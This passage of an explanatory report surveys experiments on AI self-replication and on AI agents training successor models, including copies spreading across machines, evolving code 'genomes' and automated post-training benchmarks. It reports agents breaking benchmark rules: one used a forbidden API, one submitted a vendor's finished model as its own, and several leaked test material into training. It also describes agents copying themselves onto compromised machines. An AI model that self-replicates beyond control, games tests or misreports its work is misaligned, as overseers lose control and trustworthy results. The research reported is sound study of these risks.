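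To test later generations, the team saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and ran them against new targets. The first copies replicated in 10 of 114 runs (9%), and the second copies did so in 6 of 94 runs without a refusal (6%). The targets differed at each step, so the falling rates don't show that the copies got worse.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each agent passed it on to the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. Unlike the Fudan tests, this demonstration shows that a copy can inherit everything it needs to reproduce.

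At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to leave one successor, so a lineage would not keep going if each copy tried only once. How many attempts a copy can make depends on how long it can keep running and how many suitable machines it can find, and the experiment measured neither.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had a single known kind of weakness and none of the defences a real company would use, and the researchers told the agent where the target was. They respond that other research already shows models getting better at breaking into systems, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. Outside the laboratory, they expect the main obstacle to be finding machines that are both accessible and powerful enough, since few servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors. They did not train any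 model for the task or tune the scaffolds, and doing so might have raised the success rates.

Every closed model faced the same target, so the rise between model generations does not depend on that target being realistic. Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one outside commentator singled out this rise as the new part of the research.

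### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

The need for data-centre hardware limits where a copy can run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on much cheaper devices.

The first experiment tested whether an agent running on a small model, with 9 billion weights, could cope with unfamiliar hardware. The agent got a model running on eight of nine types of machine. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B but was installing Llama 3.1 8B, so it was not copying itself.

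In another test, researchers split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 3,000-token answer would take about two hours. The test showed that such devices can run a model of that size, but not that an agent could spread to them, because the researchers, rather than an agent, had divided the model.

The test closest to reproduction used eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got copies onto all eight in four of five trials. 量子位 adds that it reached seven in the remaining trial. But the copies were of a different model, with only 8 billion weights. GLM-5.2 itself was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout.

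According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that no model had copied itself, hacked anything or shown agency, and that the researchers had set up the tests to succeed. His first point is correct for the eight-device test, because one model did the work and a different model was copied. Switching off the server would have ended the spread. The devices also required no login, which is one reason Zhou and Freeman give for treating the result as an upper limit on success with real devices. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

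Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on a forecast about small models. They found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They roughly estimate that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, the best should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Kurtzer's first objection would not apply to a model that could both run on cheap devices and direct its own copying, but the objection about unprotected devices still would. Zhou and Freeman also expect that such a model might spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double.

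Saxton's own test illustrates how limited the smallest models still were. When he let a 1-billion-weight model control three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. The model ran on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as in the TV boxes.

### Why exact copies do not evolve

The copies in these tests were exact, so copying alone increased the number of models without producing heritable variation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* that the ability to copy did not arise through evolution.

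Identical copies can still behave differently. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% at the third step. The weights were the same, so the differences must have come from something else, such as the targets or the wording of the instructions. A copy of an agent that complied would be no more likely to comply than any other copy under the same conditions.

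Selection could still act on existing differences between models. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and needed one graphics processor instead of two, so it would probably spread faster if both were copying themselves onto the same machines.

Continued evolution would need a source of new heritable differences. An agent could fine-tune a copy before starting it, or change some of its weights at random. It could also change only the text copied with the weights. 量子位 reports that in Anthropic's tests, debugging notes passed from one generation to the next raised the success rate for installing a model from 45% to as much as 84%. If some copies passed on better notes than others and therefore left more descendants, Lewontin's three conditions would hold even if every copy had the same weights.

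The offspring must also get the changed weights from its parent. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the published weights instead of sending its own. The result is the same if the parent is unmodified. But if an agent had fine-tuned itself to install software more reliably, a child that started from the published weights would lack the improvement. Each generation would start again from the original model, though it could still inherit notes or code.

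## Can a language model build and train its own offspring?

Training offspring from scratch would introduce the variation that exact copying lacks. The offspring would have to learn from what its parent writes, and language models occasionally make mistakes when they write. Hintze tested whether those mistakes are enough for evolution, first in models with 10,000 to 1.2 million weights and then in a real language model.

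Earlier researchers had built simpler versions. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, trained one to write out the program that had trained it. These copies were exact, so Schmidgall had each program randomly change a few settings in its offspring to create variation. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, instead used the networks' own copying errors as mutations. Hintze combined the two ideas in a language model that copies the program that trains its child and sometimes makes errors in the copy.

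### One text with two uses

In most of these experiments, a child inherits only a short Python program, which Hintze calls the *genome*. A controlled software environment, "the box", takes each generation through four steps:

1. It runs the genome, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. It runs the trainer on a file that contains the genome. The trainer builds a language model with random weights and trains it to respond to the phrase "Let there be life!" by writing out the whole genome.
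3. It gives the trained model that phrase and records what the model writes, one byte (here, one character) at a time.
4. It treats the result as the child's genome and returns to step 1.

The genome therefore has two uses, like von Neumann's tape. The box prevents programs from reading one another's files, so a child cannot copy its parent's weights.

Mutations arise in step 3. At each position, the model gives every possible byte *v* a score *z<sub>v</sub>*, and the box draws a byte at random with these probabilities:

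*p*(*v*) = e<sup>*z<sub>v</sub>*</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>*z<sub>w</sub>*</sup> over all possible bytes *w*)

A model that has memorised the genome well assigns nearly all of the probability to the correct byte, but sampling still occasionally produces a wrong one. More thorough training lowers this mutation rate.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, and Hintze reviewed it. It is 1,791 bytes long and trains a model with about 1.2 million weights. The box drew 20 genomes from the model in each of three successive generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. None of the other 17 worked. In one, the file name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the box could not find the trained model.

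Because these mutants had no offspring, they could not show whether mutations are heritable. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one working mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of its children had the same error, as did all 20 children of one of them.

### Which language models could write a genome?

Hintze also described the box's rules to 34 other models or versions of models and asked each for a genome. To succeed, a model had to write a genome whose offspring could also reproduce. A model that failed received an error report and could try again, for up to five rounds.

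| Group | Tested | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | 5, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | 2 (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) |
| Compressed models with up to 30 billion weights, run locally | 18 | 0 |

Two of the four flagship models that failed never produced an attempt. One was unavailable, and a content filter blocked the request to the other, Claude Opus 5.5, which had written the first genome when Hintze used it as a coding agent. Five of the seven flagship models that replied succeeded.

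Two of the successful genomes almost eliminate mutation by multiplying the trained model's scores, by 16 in GPT-6.1 Sol's genome and by 20 in Gemini 4 Argon's. If the correct byte's score is one point above a rival's, the box normally favours it by about 3 to 1. Multiplying both scores by 16 raises the odds to about 9 million to 1. Hintze's instructions defined reproduction as producing an identical genome, so multiplying the scores was a good solution to the task, but it would nearly stop a lineage from evolving.

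### How long can a genome stay intact?

Across the first ancestor's three generations, 43 of 60 genomes (71.7%) were exact copies. If every byte has the same chance *u* of being miscopied, a genome of 1,791 bytes will be copied exactly with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>1791</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.717 gives an estimated error rate of *u* ≈ 0.000186, or about one error per 5,400 bytes.

With only 60 genomes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one error per 3,500 bytes to one per 9,000. The estimate counts each place where copying went wrong as one error, because one wrong byte can make the next few wrong too, as in "ox.tering".

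As in Tierra, longer programs are less likely to be copied without errors. At the same error rate, a 10,000-byte genome would be copied intact 16% of the time, and a 50,000-byte genome less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what this means for evolution. Suppose the best type in a population produces *σ* times as many offspring as its competitors. It can persist only if more than 1/*σ* of its offspring are exact copies. Otherwise, its mutants crowd it out, even though each of them reproduces more slowly. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (Eigen, 1971), this leads to a maximum length, which in simplified form is:

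maximum length ≈ ln *σ* / *u*

This limit is called the *error threshold*. At one error per 5,400 bytes, a type with twice as many offspring as its competitors could keep about 3,700 bytes intact, and one with ten times as many could keep about 12,400. Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length, while doubling an already large reproductive advantage increases it much less. Eigen concluded that copying has to become more accurate as the inherited information grows.

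But Eigen's limit assumes that the mutants can reproduce, and all 17 mutants of Hintze's first ancestor were sterile. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, explains that a strict error threshold cannot occur where some mutations are lethal. The relevant limit here is the *extinction threshold*, which Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish from Eigen's. When every mutation is lethal, a population dies out if

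offspring per parent × share of exact copies < 1

With 20 offspring per parent, the first ancestor would leave an average of about 14 exact copies, far above the threshold of one. At the same error rate, its genome could grow to about 16,000 bytes before that average fell below one. With two offspring per parent, the limit would be about 3,700 bytes.

Comments hardly count towards these limits, because errors in them do no harm. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005) extended Eigen's formula to allow for harmless changes. Comments make up roughly 36% of Hintze's second genome. If 36% of possible changes are harmless, the maximum total length rises by more than half, but the maximum amount of working code stays about the same.

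### Selection for better copying

To see whether selection could reduce the error rate, Hintze wrote a deliberately poor replicator. Its trainer calculated the training settings from 48 comment lines, the "genes". For example, one gene made a tenfold cut to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Damage to a gene changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. The initial settings trained the model so poorly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

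Each generation had 100 places, and every model received the same computing budget of 40 units, each a trillion calculations. Training used part of the budget, and each offspring cost one unit:

number of offspring = 40 − training cost, rounded down

The ancestor's training used 15.6 units, which left enough for 24 offspring. On average, 1.3 of these were exact copies, so the ancestor was only just above the extinction threshold. The program then picked 100 at random from all the offspring to form the next generation. It did not score them, so a model could spread only by having more offspring or having more of them work.

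In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, 88 did, and the average share of exact copies had reached 92%. Two mutations explain most of the improvement:

| Version | Training cost | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| After the first mutation, which slightly enlarged the network and allowed longer training | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| After the second mutation, which raised the learning rate | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

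Each mutation deleted the line break between two genes. The trainer could not parse the merged line and skipped it, so both genes stopped working. The first mutation made training require more resources and left fewer offspring, but it was still beneficial because far more of them were exact copies. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. This was a single run, so it does not show how often or how quickly such improvements would appear.

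An earlier run from the same ancestor ended in extinction. A program chose parents in proportion to how few resources they used in training, regardless of how well they copied. A mutant with ruined genes barely trained its model, so it used very few resources and filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

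Selection for speed had worked in Schmidgall's experiment, where up to 16 programs ran at once and new ones replaced the oldest. Over 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 to 41 seconds. But Schmidgall's experiment, unlike Hintze's speed rule, required a program's network to write out the code correctly before the program could start its offspring, so a program that skipped its training would have had none.

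### What persisted in long lineages

A genome can also carry content unrelated to copying. Hintze followed three single lineages to find out what happens to that content. At each step, a program compared some of the current model's children and normally continued with the best one, even if it was worse than its parent.

| Content added to the genome | What selection favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
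| An abridged short story, 2,141 bytes long | Accurate, cheap copying | After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk to 1,282 bytes. |
| 100 facts, which the model also learned to answer as questions | Accurate, cheap copying | After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. |
| A table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game | A high score in the game | The table was perfect after 107 steps. |

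In the game, the player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Because of a blind spot between its sensors, it sometimes had to remember what it had seen. The first table handled 47.5% of cases correctly, and the best possible table without memory would have handled 77.5%. The final table relied on its memory to get every case right.

The game lineage needed plenty of variation in the table but very little in the rest of the genome. Its trainer therefore trained the model on eight versions of the genome, each with about one in 16 of the table's letters randomly redrawn. The model's predictions became uncertain for the table's letters and confident for everything else. As a result, most mutations occurred in the table, where they could be useful, whereas random copying errors can occur anywhere in the genome.

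However, the model never played the game. The box read the table directly from the genome, and a similar search that mutated the table without a language model improved about as fast. The experiment shows that a model can carry and vary a solution while continuing to reproduce, but it does not show that the model became more capable.

Mutations degraded even the reproductive process where selection did not protect it. In the game lineage, a mutation at step 2 roughly doubled the cost of making a copy, and cost did not affect which child became the next parent. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that varied the table, so it could no longer write three of the 12 possible letters.

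In the story lineage, where selection did favor copies that took fewer resources, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. This selection removed the model's attention layer, which lets a language model relate one word to another. The model could still output its genome, because that only required matching each position to a byte, but it had lost an ability that language models need for almost everything else.

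### When the weights are the inheritance

To avoid training every generation, Hintze also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the child inherits its parent's weights instead of its text. When the box prompts the model, the model writes a program that copies its weights and randomly changes a few of them, and the child inherits these changes. A mistake in the text affects how the parent makes its child, but the child writes its own text from its own weights.

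The text also contained a table for the block-catching game, and models with better tables had more offspring. Each population had 100 models with 10,761 weights each. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

No population came close to a perfect table. The initial table handled half the cases correctly, and average accuracy rose only to between 57% and 60%. The best population reached 77%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out in a *mutational meltdown*, in which harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. Most of the text was code for copying, so most mutations that changed the text damaged that code. The game lineage had avoided this problem by varying almost nothing but the table.

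Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, the model began to write a "#" in the middle of the line that changed the weights. Python ignores everything after that symbol, so the program still copied the weights but no longer altered them. Models with this change took over because none of their children had a lethal mutation, and the populations then stopped evolving. Clune and colleagues had seen non-mutating organisms win in Avida, but they had put those organisms there, whereas the change here arose by mutation in all 12 populations.

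Hintze then tried to prevent exact copying by barring any child identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out. The results cover a narrow range of very small models, so a better design might still work. But they show that preventing exact copying is not enough to keep a lineage evolving, because the changes must also preserve the ability to reproduce.

### Teaching a real language model

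A genome of a few thousand bytes can hold a training program, but not everything that a real language model knows. Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion weights, learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text, which it cannot reproduce. Its child would have to learn from whatever the parent can write. Hintze tested this as follows:

1. Hintze fine-tuned the basic version of the model to write out a genome of 14,258 bytes. This version was the parent.
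2. A program in the genome collected texts from the parent, which wrote them without any prompt.
3. A second program built a network of the same design with random weights. It trained this child to match the probabilities that the parent gave to every possible next token, which is a form of distillation.
4. At regular intervals, the second program also trained the child on the genome itself.

The child learned to copy the genome long before it learned much of the parent's knowledge. After 2 billion tokens of training, 11 of the 16 genomes it wrote were exact copies, and two more also worked. Its error rate was about one per 38,000 bytes, roughly a seventh of the first ancestor's, although 16 genomes give only a rough estimate.

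Hintze measured general ability on seven standard benchmarks, using this formula:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

On a test with four choices, for example, guessing scores 25%. If the parent scored 65% and the child 39%, recovery would be 14/40, or 35%. The child's average recovery was 36%, and it fell further behind on harder tasks:

| Test | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
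|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts passed at easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts passed at medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts passed at hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

The child kept about half of the facts the parent was most confident in but only a quarter of the others. Its outputs also matched the parent's most on text like the parent's own unprompted writing. Further generations would probably lose more in the same way, since rare content tends to disappear with repeated training on generated text. It is less clear how much additional training would help, because the curve that best fits average recovery levels off at 41% but a straight line fits about as well.

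Hintze measured these abilities for only one generation. A child trained on 800 million tokens did write a genome that trained a grandchild on 100 million tokens, but none of the grandchild's offspring worked. The first-generation child trained on 100 million tokens had also produced no working offspring, so the likely cause is too little training.

### What teaching costs

Producing the 2-billion-token child takes about two days on an H200 data-centre processor or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Renting the H200 for that long costs $100 to $200. A 10-billion-token child would take 10 to 16 days, and Hintze projects that it would answer 57 of the 100 questions. One consumer card would need about four and a half years to produce 100 such children, and Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible.

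That conclusion holds for an amateur, but less clearly for a company. At the same rental prices, training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per generation. Sixteen generations, as many as in the population experiment, would cost about $0.8 million to $1.6 million. Many companies could afford this, although the resulting models would be weak.

Teaching a more capable model would take far more computing time. The smallest model Hintze tested that could write its own working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, which had to learn its genome through fine-tuning. If training time grows in proportion to model size, training one child of the larger model on the same 2 billion tokens would take about 90 days on an H200.

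### The route that nobody has tested

The experiments show that language models can meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but the models that evolved could do little beyond reciting a text. A capable AI system designed the first genome at a researcher's request, so the results do not show that such a lineage would begin without someone setting it up. Hintze still considers tiny replicators worth watching, because they require little enough compute to evolve today and selection could adapt them to a narrow harmful task.

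Hintze suggests that a large model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on training texts that it had inherited and altered. The experiments did not include this combination. The child would keep most of its parent's knowledge, with new variation coming from changes to the texts, and each generation would require one round of fine-tuning. Hintze knows of no existing system that inherits, mutates and selects its training texts in this way.

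*persona self replication experiment*, a LessWrong forum post, describes something close to one generation of reproduction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to take on a particular personality, then had it direct the fine-tuning of an unmodified GPT-4o and of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They report that the personality carried over to both, and that the original had difficulty telling the offspring from itself. The experiment suggests that a model can pass on a personality through training, but it did not include competing variants or selection.

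Hintze would call such a lineage "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. It could still evolve by natural selection under Lewontin's principles, which allow for deliberate changes.

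## How far can today's agents train their successors?

Language models already help to train other language models. Unlike in most of Hintze's experiments, the trainer usually starts from existing weights, and it works towards a goal that people have set. Its share of the work varies:

| What the AI system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| Writes training data for itself | The goal, the training procedure and the test |
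| Fine-tunes another model | The goal, the starting model, the time limit and the test |
| Changes the training method | The goal and the test |
| Does most of the work of developing the next model | The research priorities, and whether to train and release the model |

A trained model's abilities come from its starting weights and its data as well as from whoever ran the training, so an AI system that does more of the work isn't automatically more of a parent. To judge the trainer's contribution, one can ask how the model would differ if another trainer had done the same job.

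### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger and colleagues, describes SEAL, a method that teaches a model to write its own fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the model had to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it. SEAL works in rounds:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several *self-edits*, which are texts to train on, such as statements that follow from the passage.
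2. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model on the self-edits that worked best, so that it writes more like them in the next round.

With SEAL, the share of correct answers rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Data the model wrote itself also worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a more capable OpenAI model, although GPT-4.1 had not been trained for this task as SEAL's model had. In a second experiment, on simplified visual puzzles, the model also chose training settings such as the learning rate.

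In principle, a self-edit could be any code that changes the system, including its scaffold. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that SEAL limits self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed training procedure then applies.

There is a strong case for calling the trainer in SEAL a parent, because the same model supplies the starting weights and the data. But the fine-tuned copies have no descendants. They are used only to test the self-edits, and the next version comes from training the original model on the winning ones. The model changes in place, as the README helper did. SEAL would become a form of reproduction if someone kept two differently trained copies and let each train its own successors.

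### Agents that fine-tune other models

*Post-training* turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this alone. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a test to prepare it for, one H100 data-centre processor and ten hours. The agent could search the internet but got no training data or starter code. The rules prohibited training on the test questions and submitting a different model. Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

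In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to prepare Google's Gemma-3-4B for a set of Python problems. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained Gemma again and fixed a problem with a missing file. Gemma then solved 29% of the problems, and a final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37%. Running Claude cost $4.62.

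By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a team of agents that run on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, had raised the best average score well above the March figure:

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 23.2 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
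| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1 |

In eight months, the gap between the best agent and the developers' own versions fell from 28 points to 12. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which might have narrowed the gap further.

Base models can often produce the right answer but give it in the wrong format, so some of the improvement over them requires little new ability. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples, their average score rose to 18.1 without any training. The team expected agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching the right formats, but thought approaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as distillation or reinforcement learning.

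Agents have trained models that beat the developers' own versions on narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. However, Google's version also had to converse, reason and write in many languages, while the agent could train for that one test at the expense of everything else.

Agents in the March tests nearly always fine-tuned on example answers and then adjusted the data and settings. TrainExplorer tries to broaden the search. One agent first draws up a list of possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers. In each round, the system picks an earlier training recipe and changes only one component, to isolate the effect of that change. On one base model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the list of methods and 34.2 without the rule of changing one component at a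 time.

TrainExplorer therefore produces a lineage of recipes rather than models. Each new recipe inherits all but one component from its parent, and a good recipe can have several offspring. The trained models are used to measure how well the recipes work.

It is harder to call the trained model the agent's offspring, because the base model is a better candidate for the parent. If Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same data and settings for Gemma, the resulting models would be almost the same. If either agent used that recipe on both Gemma and Qwen, the results would differ in much of their knowledge and writing style. The agent's role is closer to that of a teacher. The trained models also probably couldn't train successors of their own. Even Qwen3 Max, a far larger model, scored 7.4 when it powered the agent, no better than leaving the base models untrained.

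An agent contributes more of itself when it writes the training examples, because its traits can then pass to the student. Most agents in these tests used public datasets instead. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that the rules forbade it to generate data with OpenAI's service. After hours of poor results, it used the service anyway to have GPT-4o mini write examples. The trained model was therefore shaped in part by a third model that the researchers had never meant to involve.

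Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and finally submitted the finished version that Alibaba had released, so the "offspring" inherited nothing from the agent. An automated judge also flagged 23 cases in which agents had let test material into the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in March, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so only undetected cheating would have inflated the results.

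### Agents that change the training method

*DARWIN* (Jiang, 2026) evolved a population of programs that each trained a small language model on Shakespeare. In every generation, a language model rewrote parts of the programs, the system trained a new model with each version, and the four programs with the best results supplied the next population of ten.

Jiang's design calls for the trained models to rewrite one another's training code, but in the experiment GPT-4o-mini did all the rewriting. The trained models had only six layers and were trained on Shakespeare, so they could not have edited a Python program.

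Jiang reports a 2% improvement in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 38.50 to 37.70. But the 37.70 came from the best model of the fourth generation. The best model of the fifth and last generation scored 38.57, slightly worse than the original program's 38.50. Errors occurred in 18 of 48 training runs, and the system repaired only three. The abstract also lists a 1.26% improvement in how efficiently the programs used the processor, but in the results, efficiency fell from 0.397 to 0.392. Jiang concludes that the rewriting brought no significant improvement.

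DARWIN passes training code from one generation to the next, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote that code. A trained model influences only whether its code survives, whereas in Hintze's experiments the model had to write out the code for its child. DARWIN's models would be parents only if they did the rewriting themselves.

More capable models are much better at speeding up training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system. The model must make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

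Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells.

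An agent that improves a training method can influence many successors without being the parent of any particular one. The code that Mythos Preview sped up would train a competitor's model just as quickly. A method can affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns, but it usually contains little that would identify the agent that invented it.

### How much of the next model do agents build?

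The Chinese company MiniMax describes M2.7 as its first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. An internal version of the model built a scaffold that the company's researchers use for experiments. A researcher on the reinforcement-learning team discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data, starts the experiment, reads the logs and fixes faulty code. People step in for important decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of this workflow but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

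MiniMax also had M2.7 work alone for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming. In each round, M2.7 studied failed attempts, changed the scaffold, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It searched for better settings for generating text, wrote more specific instructions and added a check for endless repetition. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%, but none of these changes altered the model's weights. The work M2.7 did alone is therefore closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine's than to training a successor.

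Larger companies describe a similar division of labour. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in the model's training, manage its deployment and evaluate its test results. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

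In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had found that an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

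OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday doesn't imply 3.1 times as much research. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human help at least once.

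The agents' abilities were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence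 had several plausible interpretations.

Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. The tests measured how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, this length rose from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every four months. METR's new tests added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some abilities as still improving exponentially.

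The same report included a task that is harder to score, in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for building successors because someone has to decide what the next model should be good at and how to test for it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is messier than any benchmark. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measure imply that models can complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete in practice. Both figures could be right if agents are much better at isolated tasks with clear answers than at tasks that depend on unfinished work and vague requests, which are common in the day-to-day development of a successor.

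These figures place the leading laboratories between the last two rows of the opening table. Agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Anthropic likewise says AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

### Is this just engineering?

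One could describe all of this as engineering with better tools. Engineers design new processors using software that runs on older ones, and nobody considers the old processor a parent. Similarly, a company that has Claude write its training code is still the one building the next model. This description fits DARWIN and most PostTrainBench runs well, because the base model, the data and the goal come from outside the agent.

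Human control doesn't settle whether this counts as reproduction, though, since humans also control how farm animals breed. The comparison with processors also fails on inheritance, because an agent's weights affect which data it selects, which faults it notices and what it writes, whereas an old processor has no effect on which design the engineers choose. Nobody had asked for some of the agents' choices, such as using GPT-4o mini against the rules.

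The engineering view is weakest when the trainer and the base model are the same, as in SEAL, where there is no need to decide which of the two is the parent. A company would create a similar case if it started its next model from the current model's weights and had that model write or grade much of the training data. Even if people set every goal and approved every step, most of what distinguishes the successor from other companies' models would still come from its predecessor.

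If the next model starts from weights other than its trainer's, an experiment could show how much the trainer passes on to it. A company could give the same base model and goal to two agents that run on different models, then test whether each trained model resembles its own trainer more than it resembles the other agent. The laboratories' figures on code and completed tasks don't show this, because they measure only how much work agents do.

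## How faithfully do traits pass from parent to offspring?

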